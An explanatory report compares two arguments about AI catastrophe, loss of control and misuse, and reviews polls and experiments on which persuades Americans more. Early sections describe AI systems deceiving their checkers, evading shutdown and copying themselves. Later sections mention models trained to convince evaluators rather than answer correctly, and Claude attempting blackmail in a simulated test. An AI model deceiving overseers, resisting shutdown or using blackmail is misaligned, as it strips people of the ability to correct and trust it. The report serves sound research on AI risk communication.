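# Loss of Control or Misuse: Which Argument About AI Catastrophe Persuades the Public?

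## What are the two arguments, and what counts as a test between them?

Researchers, company executives and some government officials warn that artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe that kills huge numbers of people or, at the extreme, ends humanity. They give two main arguments for how this could happen. The loss-of-control argument, known in everyday speech as "rogue AI", is that AI systems could act against human interests on their own and people could not stop them. The misuse argument is that terrorists, criminals or states could use AI to cause mass harm, for example with a bioweapon. Anyone who wants the public to take the danger seriously, or to support regulation, has to choose which argument to put first. Pollsters and academics have tried both on ordinary people, but their studies differ greatly in what they can show.

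### Two routes from today's AI to catastrophe

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science that drew on more than 100 experts, defines loss of control as AI systems coming to operate outside anyone's control, with regaining it extremely costly or impossible. The report names three conditions, which form the steps of the argument. First, developers build systems that can plan over long periods, deceive the people who check them and evade attempts to shut them down. Second, at least one of these systems tends to use its abilities against what people intend. Third, people have deployed that system where it can do damage, such as with access to an energy grid, a financial system or cloud computers on which it could run copies of itself. The system then acts, and its operators try to stop it but fail.

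Misalignment, an AI system's pursuit of goals its makers did not intend, is the usual explanation for why a machine would act against their wishes. It can arise without anyone designing the system to be hostile. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. In another, human feedback made AI systems better at convincing evaluators that their answers were correct, but no better at answering correctly. Proponents of the loss-of-control argument expect errors of this kind to become dangerous in far more capable systems.

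Experts disagree about how likely that is. Some consider human extinction plausible. Others think that AI systems will never acquire the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Bengio and colleagues, using evidence published before December 2025, judged that AI systems at the time could not yet cause a loss of control.

The misuse argument is that someone who wants to do harm could use AI to do it. Engineering a new pathogen has so far taken rare expertise, specialised equipment and years of failed experiments. In July 2026, the Axios column *Behind the Curtain* described how AI might change that, in a scenario it called plausible rather than likely. A hostile state or a well-funded individual uses a powerful model to work out how to make a known pathogen more dangerous. The model proposes candidates, someone produces them with increasingly cheap gene-editing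 tools, and the disease spreads before health authorities identify it.

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argues in *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay, that mass killing takes both motive and ability, and that few people have both. Someone with the training to release a plague tends to have a promising career and a lot to lose, while the "disturbed loner" who wants to kill lacks the skill. A model that could walk anyone through the work would give the loner the skill of a trained virologist. The main doubt is about obstacles other than knowledge, since Bengio and colleagues find it hard to assess how much material barriers still hold attackers back.

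Amodei's essay also shows that the two arguments differ in who causes the harm, the AI itself or a person using it. He asks the reader to imagine a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", millions of AI systems more capable than any Nobel laureate, and to think about it as a national security adviser would. One worry is the country's own goals. To discuss misuse, he assumes instead that the country follows instructions, like a force of mercenaries, so the danger comes from whoever hires it. Making AI perfectly obedient would remove the danger of losing control but not the danger of misuse, because the AI would also obey a terrorist.

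Some scenarios involve both misuse and loss of control. Bengio and colleagues note that somebody might design or instruct an AI system to undermine human control, either out of malice or because they believe people should have less control over AI. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists the deliberate release of highly autonomous systems among the ways control could be lost. In these scenarios, a person's deliberate act leads to the loss of control, so responses to a survey message based on one would not show which argument was more persuasive.

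### Cause and severity

Loss of control and misuse are possible causes of a catastrophe, but public debate often confuses the cause with the severity of the result under the term existential risk, which means a risk of human extinction or permanent disempowerment. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) quotes a statement that leading AI scientists and chief executives signed in May 2023. The signatories wanted the world to treat "the risk of extinction from AI" as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, but they named no cause. A person who agrees with them may be picturing rogue machines, an engineered virus or nothing in particular, and so may anyone who tells a pollster that AI could end humanity.

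*California SB 53* (2025), a law on developers of the most advanced AI models, separates cause from severity more carefully. It sets the threshold for "catastrophic risk" at death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. It then lists what a model would have to do to contribute to such harm. One entry is giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, which is misuse. Another is evading the control of its developer or user, which is loss of control. The remaining entry covers cyberattacks and crimes such as murder or theft that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. These could be either, depending on whether anyone set the model to the task.

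Definitions of "catastrophic" also differ in how much harm they require. Axios reported on a survey of 272 researchers by MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland, whose organisers set the threshold at more than one million deaths or $100 billion in damage. That is 20,000 times the number of people in California's threshold and 100 times the dollar amount.

Suppose a message test has one group read that rogue AI could wipe out humanity and another read that terrorists could use AI to kill thousands. If the first group comes away more alarmed, the reason may be the cause of the disaster or the number of deaths. Researchers call this second difference a confound. A clean comparison would hold the number of deaths fixed and change only who or what causes them.

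### Who makes these arguments now

A prominent recent use of the misuse argument is the open letter *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), which appeared on June 3, 2026, as the biotechnology news outlet GEN reported in *Open Letter* (2026). The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a US think tank, helped organise it. Its signatories include the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, along with biologists, former national security officials and manufacturers of synthetic DNA. They wrote that AI systems now outperform PhD-level virologists on questions about laboratory procedures in the virologists' own fields, and that the knowledge barriers that have kept bioweapons from bad actors may erode. They also called the evidence on present-day threats "genuinely mixed".

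The letter's signatories asked for a law requiring sellers of synthetic DNA to check orders for dangerous sequences, verify their customers and keep records. They did not ask for rules on AI models, and they added that support for screening does not depend on any particular view of AI. Someone persuaded by the misuse argument could therefore want tighter control of synthetic DNA but no new control of AI, so answers to a poll question about "regulation" may depend on which kind respondents have in mind.

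Three months later, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, listed losing control of AI systems alongside misuse for cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and called for slower development. He also warned that the internet could fall to swarms of rogue agents, perhaps within six months, as CBS News reported in *Anthropic CEO calls for slowdown of AI development amid safety concerns*. In a November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he wrote that preventing misuse depends on the safeguards developers put in place and how they test them, while preventing loss of control depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can look inside it, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong.

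Institutions give the two dangers unequal attention. According to *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), the mandate of South Korea's AI safety institute includes loss of control, while the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation focuses mainly on weapons and cybersecurity. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) found a similar emphasis to the US center's when they scored the safety policies of twelve AI companies in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. The policies focused on preset categories such as weapons and cyberattack, and their measures against loss of control were "vastly underdeveloped".

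### How to measure persuasion

In a survey experiment, random assignment determines which message each respondent sees. This makes the groups similar at the start, apart from chance differences, in age, politics, knowledge of AI and every other trait, including unmeasured ones. If the groups then answer differently, the messages are the likely reason. A control group sees no message or an irrelevant one, and its answers show what people would have thought anyway. Without a control group, a researcher who finds equal concern after two messages cannot tell whether both worked or neither did. The effect size is the difference between the average answer in a message group and that in the control group.

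Hoes and Gilardi ran three experiments of this kind between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants in all, 1,500 of them British and most of the rest American. They preregistered the experiments, recording their hypotheses in advance so that they could not pick convenient ones afterwards. One group read five news headlines, with opening lines, about existential threats from AI. Another group read about immediate harms, a third about benefits, and the control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect the answers.

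The existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. A 0.28-point rise is equivalent to 28 in every 100 readers moving up one point and the rest not changing their rating. The third experiment also used a ten-point scale, on which the effect was 0.31 points, but this was not statistically significant after correction for the number of hypotheses. The correction matters because Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses, and at the usual 5% threshold three or four of them would come out positive by chance alone.

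They mainly wanted to know whether talk of extinction distracts people from present-day harms such as bias and misinformation, and they found no consistent evidence that it does. In the second experiment, people who had read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a result just short of significance after correction, but the larger third experiment showed no such drop. Participants still rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

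This design suits a comparison of loss of control with misuse, but the messages would have to change. Hoes and Gilardi describe the existential narrative as one in which AI systems elude human control, with potentially catastrophic results, so it combines a cause with a level of severity. Their immediate harms include some misuse, such as deepfake pornography, but nothing on the scale of a bioweapon. A head-to-head test, one that compares the two arguments on the same outcome in the same population, would need to replace the headlines about immediate harms with headlines about AI-assisted mass killing.

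A test between the two warnings might also need more people, because their effects are probably similar and a small gap is hard to detect. Hoes and Gilardi's first sample of 3,000, split evenly four ways, gives 750 people per group. If answers on a five-point scale have a standard deviation, or typical spread around the average, of one point, the margin of error on the gap between two groups is 1.96 × √(1/750 + 1/750), or about 0.10 points. An effect of 0.28 is well above that margin. To detect a gap of 0.10 between two messages four times out of five, a researcher would need nearly 1,600 people per group. For the same reason, a study can detect a difference between one message and the control group, but not between the other message and the control group, and still not detect a difference between the two messages.

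### Five designs, from strongest to weakest

Few studies that present both arguments to the public come close to meeting this standard. The ranking below is based on what each study's design can show about persuasion.

1. Randomized messages with a control group come first. For example, chance sends a third of 3,000 people to a text on rogue AI, a third to a text on AI-made bioweapons and a third to no text, and all of them then rate the likelihood of an AI catastrophe. The researcher learns how far each argument moves opinion, at least for the minutes after reading. The design can still miss a real difference through a ceiling effect: if nine people in ten in the control group already want regulation, no message has much room to work.

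2. Before-and-after questions track the same people: a pollster asks how worried they are about AI, shows them a warning about rogue AI, and asks again. Any rise has rival explanations, since people may guess what the pollster hopes to hear or simply think harder the second time. If chance decides which of two warnings people see, those disturbances should affect both groups about equally. The comparison between the warnings is then much more trustworthy than the size of either rise.

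3. In MaxDiff, short for maximum difference scaling, respondents repeatedly pick the most and least compelling message from a small set; someone might see four one-line warnings, mark the strongest and the weakest, and then get four more. Nobody can call everything "very convincing", and an analyst can rank dozens of messages from the picks. The ranks are only relative, though. The winning message may move no one, and people are poor judges of what would change their own minds.

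4. A forced choice makes respondents pick one of two options, as in "Which worries you more, AI that escapes human control or terrorists who use AI?" The answers reveal a preference that people may have held for years, from a single comparison in a single wording. A respondent terrified of both dangers and one who shrugs at both count the same.

5. Dial tests are focus groups whose members turn a dial to rate a message as they hear it; thirty voters might listen to a speech on AI while a line on a screen dips at the word "extinction". A speechwriter can use this to find the phrase that grates. But the group is small, its members react to the speaker as well as the argument, and approval in the moment is a long way from a changed opinion.

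The order would be different for other questions. For example, a forced choice put to a large representative sample is better than an experiment on volunteers for learning which danger people already fear more. Hoes and Gilardi recruited through Prolific, an online platform for research participants, and balanced their samples only by ideology and gender. Such samples are good enough for comparing one group with another but less reliable for estimating how worried a whole country is.

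## Which argument raises people's estimate of catastrophe more?

Nobody can yet say with confidence. One small set of polls tested versions of both arguments on Americans and measured how much each changed their estimates of the danger. Arguments about human affairs getting out of hand raised estimates slightly more than arguments about AI systems overpowering people. But so few respondents read each argument that the order could easily be due to chance, and only one of the leading arguments closely resembles the misuse argument. Other studies have measured how people respond to warnings about loss of control, but they didn't include a misuse warning for comparison.

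### The AI Impacts polls

AI Impacts is a research group known for its surveys of AI researchers. In 2024, Katja Grace and Nathan Young compiled the group's list of ten arguments that AI is an existential risk. They ran a poll to see whether the arguments they found weakest would also fail with the public. The results confused them, and they eventually ran three more polls. Grace published the findings on September 4, 2024, as *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, warning that the work was "small and scrappy" and had not been carefully checked for errors.

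About 570 Americans took part, 500 of them in the main round. Each first estimated how likely very advanced AI would be to cause human extinction or substantial disempowerment. They then read one of eleven arguments, wrote what they thought of it, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and gave their estimate again. Ten of the arguments were real. The eleventh was introduced like the others, as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but it said only that AI might contribute substantially to music production. The people who read it serve as the control group. This is close to the strongest design, which randomly assigns messages and includes a control group, but Grace does not say whether the arguments were assigned at random.

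In the main round, 65% of respondents gave the same estimate both times, 20% raised it and 15% lowered it. For the ten real arguments, the average estimate rose by about 1.3 percentage points, a small change given that estimates averaged 24%, with a median of 11%. The evidence for a rise is also weak. Among 500 people, those percentages mean that about 100 raised their estimate and 75 lowered it. A split at least that uneven would occur about 7% of the time even if the arguments had no tendency to push people either way.

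Counterarguments had a much bigger effect. In the first round, which had about 40 people, Grace and Young listed objections under each argument. One objection to the argument that AI will dominate humans because it will be more intelligent was that elephants are much more intelligent than beetles but have not clearly dominated them. After reading, seven people raised their estimates, 21 lowered them and 12 left them unchanged. Many of those who lowered them said they had found the argument fairly compelling. A split of 21 to 7 would happen by chance about once in 80 tries. When Grace and Young removed the objections in later rounds, estimates rose overall. People usually encounter warnings about AI alongside rebuttals, so the effect of an argument read alone may not last long outside a poll.

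The answer format also affected the results. Some people typed a number, some moved a slider and some clicked a button for a range such as 5–25%. Slider users changed their estimates far more often in both directions, probably because it is hard to hit the same spot twice. Button users started lower, which Young attributes to the buttons for "less than 1%" and "1–5%" making small numbers seem more acceptable. To calculate averages, AI Impacts treated each button as roughly the geometric mean of its range, which is about 2% for the 1–5% button and 11% for the 5–25% button. A slight change of mind that moved a respondent from the first of these buttons to the second could therefore count as an increase of nine percentage points.

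How compelling people find an argument is evidently a poor guide to whether it makes them more worried. The dummy argument did badly at raising estimates, as it should have, though two of the real arguments did no better. Yet respondents rated the dummy the third most compelling of the eleven. They may have been judging whether AI will help to make music, which is easy to believe, rather than whether this threatens anyone. One respondent rated a real argument 4 out of 5 and then cut their estimate from 26% to zero.

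An appeal to expert opinion performed worst. Respondents read that experts often see a substantial chance of human extinction, such as 5%. The median respondent had said 11%, so many people learned that experts were less worried than they were. One reader of Grace's post suggested that respondents shifted towards the experts' number. If so, the number caused the poor result, and a test that put a figure in a rogue AI message but not in a bioweapon message would have the same problem.

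### Do the leading arguments amount to misuse?

Grace described the three most effective arguments, "human non-alignment", "catastrophic tools" and "speed", as being about normal human processes getting out of hand. Three arguments about "bad new agents" ranked below them: "second species", "competent non-aligned agents" and "inferiority". The texts of the arguments, which Grace and Young had posted in August 2024 as *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, don't fit well with reading this ranking as a win for misuse over loss of control. The table sorts the arguments by who or what causes the catastrophe.

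| Argument | Reasoning in brief | Cause of the catastrophe | Effect on estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human non-alignment | AI gives some people the power to create a future that most others would find catastrophic | People, but not necessarily malicious ones | Top three |
| Catastrophic tools | AI speeds up the development of dangerous technologies and puts them in more hands | Mainly misuse, partly accident | Top three |
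| Speed | AI makes events move too fast for people to steer them | Neither a hostile AI nor a hostile person | Top three |
| Second species | AI surpasses people as people surpassed other animals, and dominates them | Loss of control | Middle |
| Competent non-aligned agents | Highly capable AI systems pursue goals that conflict with human welfare | Loss of control through misalignment | Middle |
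| Inferiority | AI becomes better at making decisions, so people hand most decisions over to it | Loss of control without a struggle | Middle |
| Powerful black boxes | Developers do not understand how their systems work, so powerful ones may do great unintended damage | Closest to misalignment | Near the bottom |
| Multi-agent dynamics | AI intensifies competition that leaves everyone worse off | Neither | Near the bottom |
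| Large impacts | AI will change the world enormously, and large changes tend to bring large risks | None given | Near the bottom |
| Expert opinion | Experts see a substantial chance of extinction or disempowerment | None given | Last |
| Music production (dummy) | AI may contribute substantially to making music | No catastrophe | Third from last |

"Catastrophic tools" is the closest to the misuse argument, but its text includes no terrorist, virus or attack. A longer page, AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from catastrophic tools*, divides the argument into four versions, only two of which require someone who wants to do harm. In one, a small group obtains a technology so destructive that nobody else can defend against it. In the other, AI does work that a genocidal project would once have had to recruit many people to do. In the remaining two, dangerous inventions arrive sooner, before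 the world is ready, or powerful technologies cause accidents. Someone who read the short text in the poll could have been thinking of any of these.

In the "human non-alignment" argument, people cause the catastrophe, but they do not have to be criminals. AI Impacts' *List of arguments that AI poses an existential risk to humanity* gives the example of a utilitarian, a deep ecologist and a Christian who can agree on policy today. Given unlimited power, the utilitarian might replace the world with machines that produce pleasure, the ecologist might return it to nature, and the Christian might fill it with magnificent churches. Each would be horrified by what the others had done. A respondent might instead have imagined a dictator with an army of machines, which would be misuse, but the argument does not require a dictator.

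The "Speed" argument fits neither the loss-of-control category nor the misuse category. Grace counts it among the human processes, although its full title is "Loss of control via speed". In this argument, people lose control only because they have no time to make considered choices. No AI system works against them, and nobody uses AI as a weapon.

That leaves one argument mostly about misuse and three clearly about loss of control. "Catastrophic tools" raised estimates more than any of those three, even though the survey question may have favored them. Respondents estimated the chance of extinction or disempowerment, and disempowerment is the outcome described in the loss-of-control arguments. Someone newly convinced that terrorists could use AI to kill a hundred million people would have had no reason to change their answer, because humanity would survive such an attack and remain in charge.

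The texts also differ in their number of steps (some have four, others two), and some are much more abstract than others. Researchers who set out to compare messages usually try to remove such differences. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, a study of how stories about AI risk affect people's concern, used stories that the researchers drafted with ChatGPT and then edited to keep length and tone constant. But Grace and Young wrote their list to explain the arguments, and only later decided to poll people on it.

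### Could the order be luck?

Dividing 500 people among eleven arguments gives about 45 readers for each. The precision of each argument's average depends on how much individual changes varied. A standard deviation of 10 percentage points is a reasonable assumption. Because 65% of respondents did not change their estimates, it would mean that the rest typically moved about 17 points up or down.

On that assumption, the standard error for one argument's average change is 10/√45, or 1.5 points. The standard error for the gap between two arguments is √2 times as large, or 2.1 points, which gives a 95% margin of error of about 4 points either way. The average effect of reading any real argument was 1.3 points, so one argument would have had to beat another by about three times that amount for anyone to be confident it was better. Even if the standard deviation of individual changes were 8 points,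 the margin would be 3.3 points, and at 15 points it would be 6.2.

If all ten real arguments had exactly the same effect, the highest and lowest results would still differ by about 4.6 points on average, because different people read each argument. Pooling similar arguments helps a little. Comparing all the readers of the three "human process" arguments with all the readers of the three "agent" arguments puts about 136 people on each side and cuts the margin of error to 2.4 points, still nearly twice the average effect. Reliably detecting a one-point gap between two arguments would take about 1,600 readers for each.

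The ranking can also be checked without any assumption about the standard deviation. There are 20 ways to choose the top three of six arguments, so if all six were equally persuasive, the three "human process" arguments would take those places one time in 20. That would be suggestive if Grace and Young had fixed the groups beforehand, but Grace introduces them only when describing the results, and people can find a theme in almost any three winners. Luck also explains the result more easily as the comparison narrows to misuse against loss of control. Without "speed", which fits neither category, the chance that the other two "human process" arguments would both beat the three "agent" arguments is one in ten. Without "human non-alignment" as well, the chance that "catastrophic tools" would beat the three "agent" arguments is one in four.

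### Warnings about loss of control alone

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) describes a much larger shift after a public lecture at Harvard University on March 11, 2026. The subject was *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. As the title suggests, the danger in the book does not depend on who builds the AI or what they want from it, so the lecture presented the loss-of-control argument alone. Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, such as that AI systems trained on human writing may be better placed to understand human values. Audience questions took another 13 minutes.

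Before and after the event, attendees estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, assuming that companies developed it largely unimpeded. They chose from seven ranges. Of roughly 180 attendees, 89 completed both surveys. Their median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, or from 50% to 70% using the midpoints. The median overstates the change because it could only move in steps of a whole range. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates, six lowered them and 54 didn't change them.

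Newcomers to the subject raised their estimates most. Among the 15 people who had heard only a little about it, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them, and the average rise was 12 points. The average rise was 3 points among the 32 who had heard a great deal. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them, though ten people are too few to support any conclusion about experts. These groups had started with similar estimates, so the newcomers' larger rise was not just the result of starting lower.

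The mean rise of 6.4 points is about five times the average in the AI Impacts poll, but this comparison doesn't show that loss of control is the stronger argument. The Harvard audience listened to a practised speaker for an hour, while AI Impacts' respondents read a few lines of text. The audience had also chosen to attend a talk about a book with an alarming title, and its initial median estimate was more than four times that of the AI Impacts respondents. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that people may have felt social pressure to give higher numbers after the talk, even anonymously. Forty people answered only the first survey, and some of them may have been less impressed by the talk. There was no control group, and no similar audience heard an equally good lecture on AI-designed pandemics for comparison.

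The Harvard event suggests that a warning can still raise people's estimates when they also hear objections to it. The audience heard counterarguments along with Soares's answers and mostly raised their estimates, whereas AI Impacts' respondents mostly lowered theirs when they saw counterarguments with no reply. A reader of Grace's post had proposed adding such replies to future polls. The two studies differ in too many other ways to tell whether the replies explain the different results.

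An experiment on a different question shows how badly a before-and-after comparison can mislead. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) mainly tested whether describing AI in human terms changes how people see it, and found little sign that it does. The analysis covered 815 Americans who were randomly assigned to different reading packets. Most read neutral explanations of language models, the technology behind chatbots, or of recommendation systems, which suggest films and products. But 97 read a "Doomsday" packet on the dangers of AI. It included passages on AI systems that seek power or whose goals drift, and an account of a simulated test in which Anthropic's model Claude attempted blackmail. Most of the packet was about loss of control, but it also included an article in which the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton worried about false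 information flooding the internet.

Everyone said how far they agreed with three statements about losing control to AI before reading, and with three different ones afterwards. The later statements were harder to accept, so a drop in agreement doesn't by itself mean that the reading reassured people. One of the early statements was merely that AI systems can influence people's opinions, while one of the later ones was that humans may become unable to turn advanced AI off. Agreement fell by 0.14 points on a five-point scale in the Doomsday group, which read seven or eight pages of warnings, and by between 0.29 and 0.75 points in the groups with neutral packets.

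The fairest comparison is with people who read neutral texts about language models, since the other neutral groups read about film suggestions. In the published averages, Doomsday readers scored about 0.21 points higher than this group, with a margin of error of roughly 0.18 if answers varied as much in the neutral groups as in the Doomsday group. The warnings therefore probably raised concern about loss of control modestly. Hou and colleagues do not make this comparison, and they judged the change within the Doomsday group inconclusive. They found a clearer effect when they asked the same question twice. Doomsday readers' view of AI's overall effect on society became 0.40 points more negative, while views in the neutral groups became slightly more positive.

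Hoes and Gilardi still provide the largest randomized evidence that such warnings work. Their headlines about existential threats raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm. In their first experiment, the headlines also raised ratings of AI's capability to cause immediate harms by 0.18 points on a five-point scale. In the third experiment, that rise was 0.12 points, which was not significant after correction. A warning about one danger may therefore make AI seem more dangerous in general. If messages about rogue AI also make people more afraid of terrorists with AI, or the reverse, researchers who ask each group only about the danger it has just read about will miss part of each message's effect.

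## Which message do people say would move them to act?

A warning can raise people's estimate of the danger without moving them to act. In October 2025, three organisations asked 1,063 Americans which messages about AI would do most to get them to take actions such as signing a petition or writing to a politician. Messages about jobs and children did best, those about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, and those about existential risk came last. The weapons and existential risk themes don't closely match the misuse and loss-of-control arguments, so their order is weak evidence that misuse is more persuasive. The survey only ranked the messages against each other, so it can't show whether any of them would get people to act.

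### How the test worked

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of 18 messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, wrote the paper with the Seismic Foundation, which studies public attitudes to AI, and the campaign agency Blue State, according to the centre's summary of the same name. The messages were similar in length but used different tactics, such as stating a risk, appealing to consensus or telling a story.

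The test used MaxDiff. Each respondent saw 15 screens of four randomly chosen messages and marked the most and least compelling message on each. For example, a respondent might see messages about jobs, children, weapons and existential risk, and mark jobs as most compelling and existential risk as least. The jobs message would then gain a point, the existential risk message would lose one, and the other two scores would not change.

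Across the whole sample, 1,063 people saw 15 screens of four messages, which makes 63,780 showings. Divided among 18 messages, that is about 3,540 showings each, or three or four per respondent. A simple way to score a message is:

score = (times picked as most compelling − times picked as least compelling) ÷ times shown

Suppose a message appears 3,540 times, and respondents pick it as most compelling 1,100 times and as least compelling 750 times. Its score is (1,100 − 750) ÷ 3,540, or about +0.10. A message that appears equally often but has 600 picks as most compelling and 1,250 as least compelling scores about −0.18. Scores range from −1, for a message picked as least compelling every time it appears, to +1, for one picked as most compelling every time.

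A score of zero means that respondents picked the message as most compelling exactly as often as they picked it as least compelling. A dull message might get 200 picks of each kind, and a divisive one might get 1,200 of each. A message that scores zero can still affect people. Respondents pick one most compelling and one least compelling message on every screen, so the 18 scores must average about zero however persuasive the messages are. Even if every message would persuade people to visit their representative's office, the weakest would still get a negative score.

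Sampling error is a smaller problem here than in the AI Impacts polls, where only about 45 people read each argument. Each theme appeared about 10,600 times. If all choices were independent, the 95% margin of error on a theme's score would be about 0.013. But one person's choices are not independent, and if everyone gave the same verdict on a theme each time they saw it, the margin would be about 0.04. People could also compare the two catastrophe themes directly. If every set of four messages was equally likely, a weapons message and an existential message appeared together on 27% of screens, or about 4,300 times.

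The design had no group that saw only one kind of message or no messages at all. With 15 random screens, nearly every respondent saw nearly every message. Trippenbach and colleagues could therefore learn which message people preferred, but not how reading any one message affected them.

### Which themes did best, and with whom

| Theme | Overall result | Most receptive groups |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | Highest | People aged 65 and over with adult children |
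| Children | High, with little difference between its three messages | People aged 65 and over with adult children; women |
| Weapons of mass destruction | Modest | Trump voters and the oldest respondents |
| Inequality | More picks as least persuasive | People aged 25 to 34 |
| Mental health | More picks as least persuasive, largely because of one message | People aged 35 to 44 |
| Existential risk | Lowest | People aged 18 to 24, who still ranked it only fourth |

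Trippenbach and colleagues call existential risk the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics" in their abstract, but their detailed results differ slightly. It was the worst or second-worst theme in most groups, but fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24. That exception may not mean much. If the sample matched the US adult population, it included only about 120 people of that age, and the margin of error on their score for a theme would be at least 0.04 and possibly three times as large.

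The weapons messages appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents, which Trippenbach and colleagues attribute to a worldview centred on security. These messages might therefore work better in a campaign aimed at conservatives than their overall ranking suggests. The researchers also think worries about global security at the time probably raised the weapons scores, and note that they ran the test a few days before the Netflix debut of *A House of Dynamite*, a film about a nuclear missile fired at the United States.

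One of the three messages in the mental health theme, "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore," was so disliked that it lowered the theme's average. The other two averaged about zero, but choices varied a lot, so they appealed to some people and put others off. If a theme's three messages score 0, 0 and −0.30, its average is −0.10, and a reader who sees only that average may conclude that the subject is unpopular.

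The same caution applies to existential risk. With its large sample, the study measured precisely how people responded to three messages about extinction, but there are many other ways to warn about it. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that the theme mattered more than the tactic, since jobs and children beat the other themes however the messages presented them. They also acknowledge that they tested few messages compared with the possible variations in theme and style.

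### Do the themes match the two arguments?

Trippenbach and colleagues sorted their messages by theme, not by who or what causes the harm. The theme "existential risk" refers to an outcome, so it would include both "AI could wipe out humanity," which leaves the cause open, and "AI systems may stop obeying us, and we won't be able to switch them off," which makes the loss-of-control argument. A poor score for the first message would be weak evidence of how people respond to the second.

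"Weapons of mass destruction" refers to a means of killing, so a message about them can concern either misuse or handing decisions to AI. "Terrorists could use AI to build a deadly virus" is the misuse argument. "Armies are letting AI decide when to launch nuclear missiles" is also about weapons, but the danger is that people have handed a decision to a machine. Someone who finds the second message compelling may be more afraid of AI than of terrorists.

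The paper's discussion of the results doesn't separate these possibilities. It describes the existential messages as appeals about "diffuse or long-term threats", which faults them for being vague and distant, and its conclusion moves between extinction, catastrophe and loss of control as though they were one subject. Trippenbach and colleagues also describe a segment of the public they call "World Guardians", affluent and socially progressive people who follow the news closely, and list AI decision-making in warfare among the existential risks that worry this group. A warning about AI-run weapons could therefore fit either theme in the test.

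The result supports the claim that Americans in late 2025 found warnings about weapons more compelling than warnings about existential risk, but it is weak evidence that they found misuse more compelling than loss of control. That evidence would be stronger if all three existential messages had described AI systems escaping human control, all three weapons messages had described people using AI to kill, and both sets had involved the same number of deaths.

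### Why might existential risk have come last?

Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid thinking about death. They draw on terror management theory, which describes how people protect themselves from the knowledge that they will die. On this account, a reader who sees the word "extinction" turns to something else before weighing the argument. But the children's theme did very well, and participants in the researchers' focus groups repeatedly brought up Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, two teenagers who died by suicide after using chatbots. People were evidently willing to think about those deaths. Avoidance also doesn't obviously explain why messages about weapons of mass destruction did better than messages about existential risk, since both involve killing on a huge scale.

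Another suggested explanation is that people underestimate exponential growth. If some ability of AI systems doubled every six months, it would be about 1,000 times greater after five years. Someone who expected every six months to add the same amount as the first would guess 11 times. People who make this mistake would expect AI to remain roughly as capable as it is now, so a warning about machines that overpower humanity would sound remote. This could explain why the message about weapons did better, since a terrorist with a slightly improved chatbot is easier to imagine than an AI system that nobody can stop.

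Their remaining explanation is that people have no personal point of reference for extinction. Psychologists have found that people remember information better when they relate it to themselves, and most people can relate a warning about jobs or children to their own lives. This explanation fits the top of the ranking fairly well, although people without children ranked the messages about children second. It doesn't explain the gap between weapons and existential risk, since few Americans have personal experience of either.

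*If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* offers some support for focusing a message on individual people. In the study, 1,794 people from the US, the UK and Australia each read one short story about an AI risk, such as a harmful chatbot or the design of chemical weapons. Each story had two versions, one about an individual victim and one that gave statistics on the scale of the problem. Every story raised concern, but the stories about victims raised it significantly more. The chemical weapons story shows that a writer can illustrate the misuse argument with an individual victim, and the same should be possible for loss of control. The victims were other people, though, so the study doesn't test whether people respond more strongly to dangers that affect themselves.

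It also fits awkwardly with the MaxDiff result, in which the therapist message told a personal story and did badly. Trippenbach and colleagues concluded that plain statements of risk work better than vivid but detached stories. The conflict may arise only because the therapist message was a single sentence, which is hardly a story. Or a story can make people more worried even if they would not pick it as the most compelling message. The AI Impacts polls showed a similar mismatch, with respondents rating an irrelevant argument about music among the most compelling.

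Trippenbach and colleagues call their use of the psychological theories "inferential" and acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that the mechanisms in those theories operate with AI. They propose controlled studies that show people different descriptions of AI risk and measure both attitudes and behaviour.

### Saying and doing

People often misjudge what would make them act. The jobs messages did best in the test, but participants in the focus groups rarely connected a threat to their own job with political action. Many thought it was up to them to retrain or protect their position. A respondent can therefore sincerely pick the jobs message 15 times without ever writing to a politician about it.

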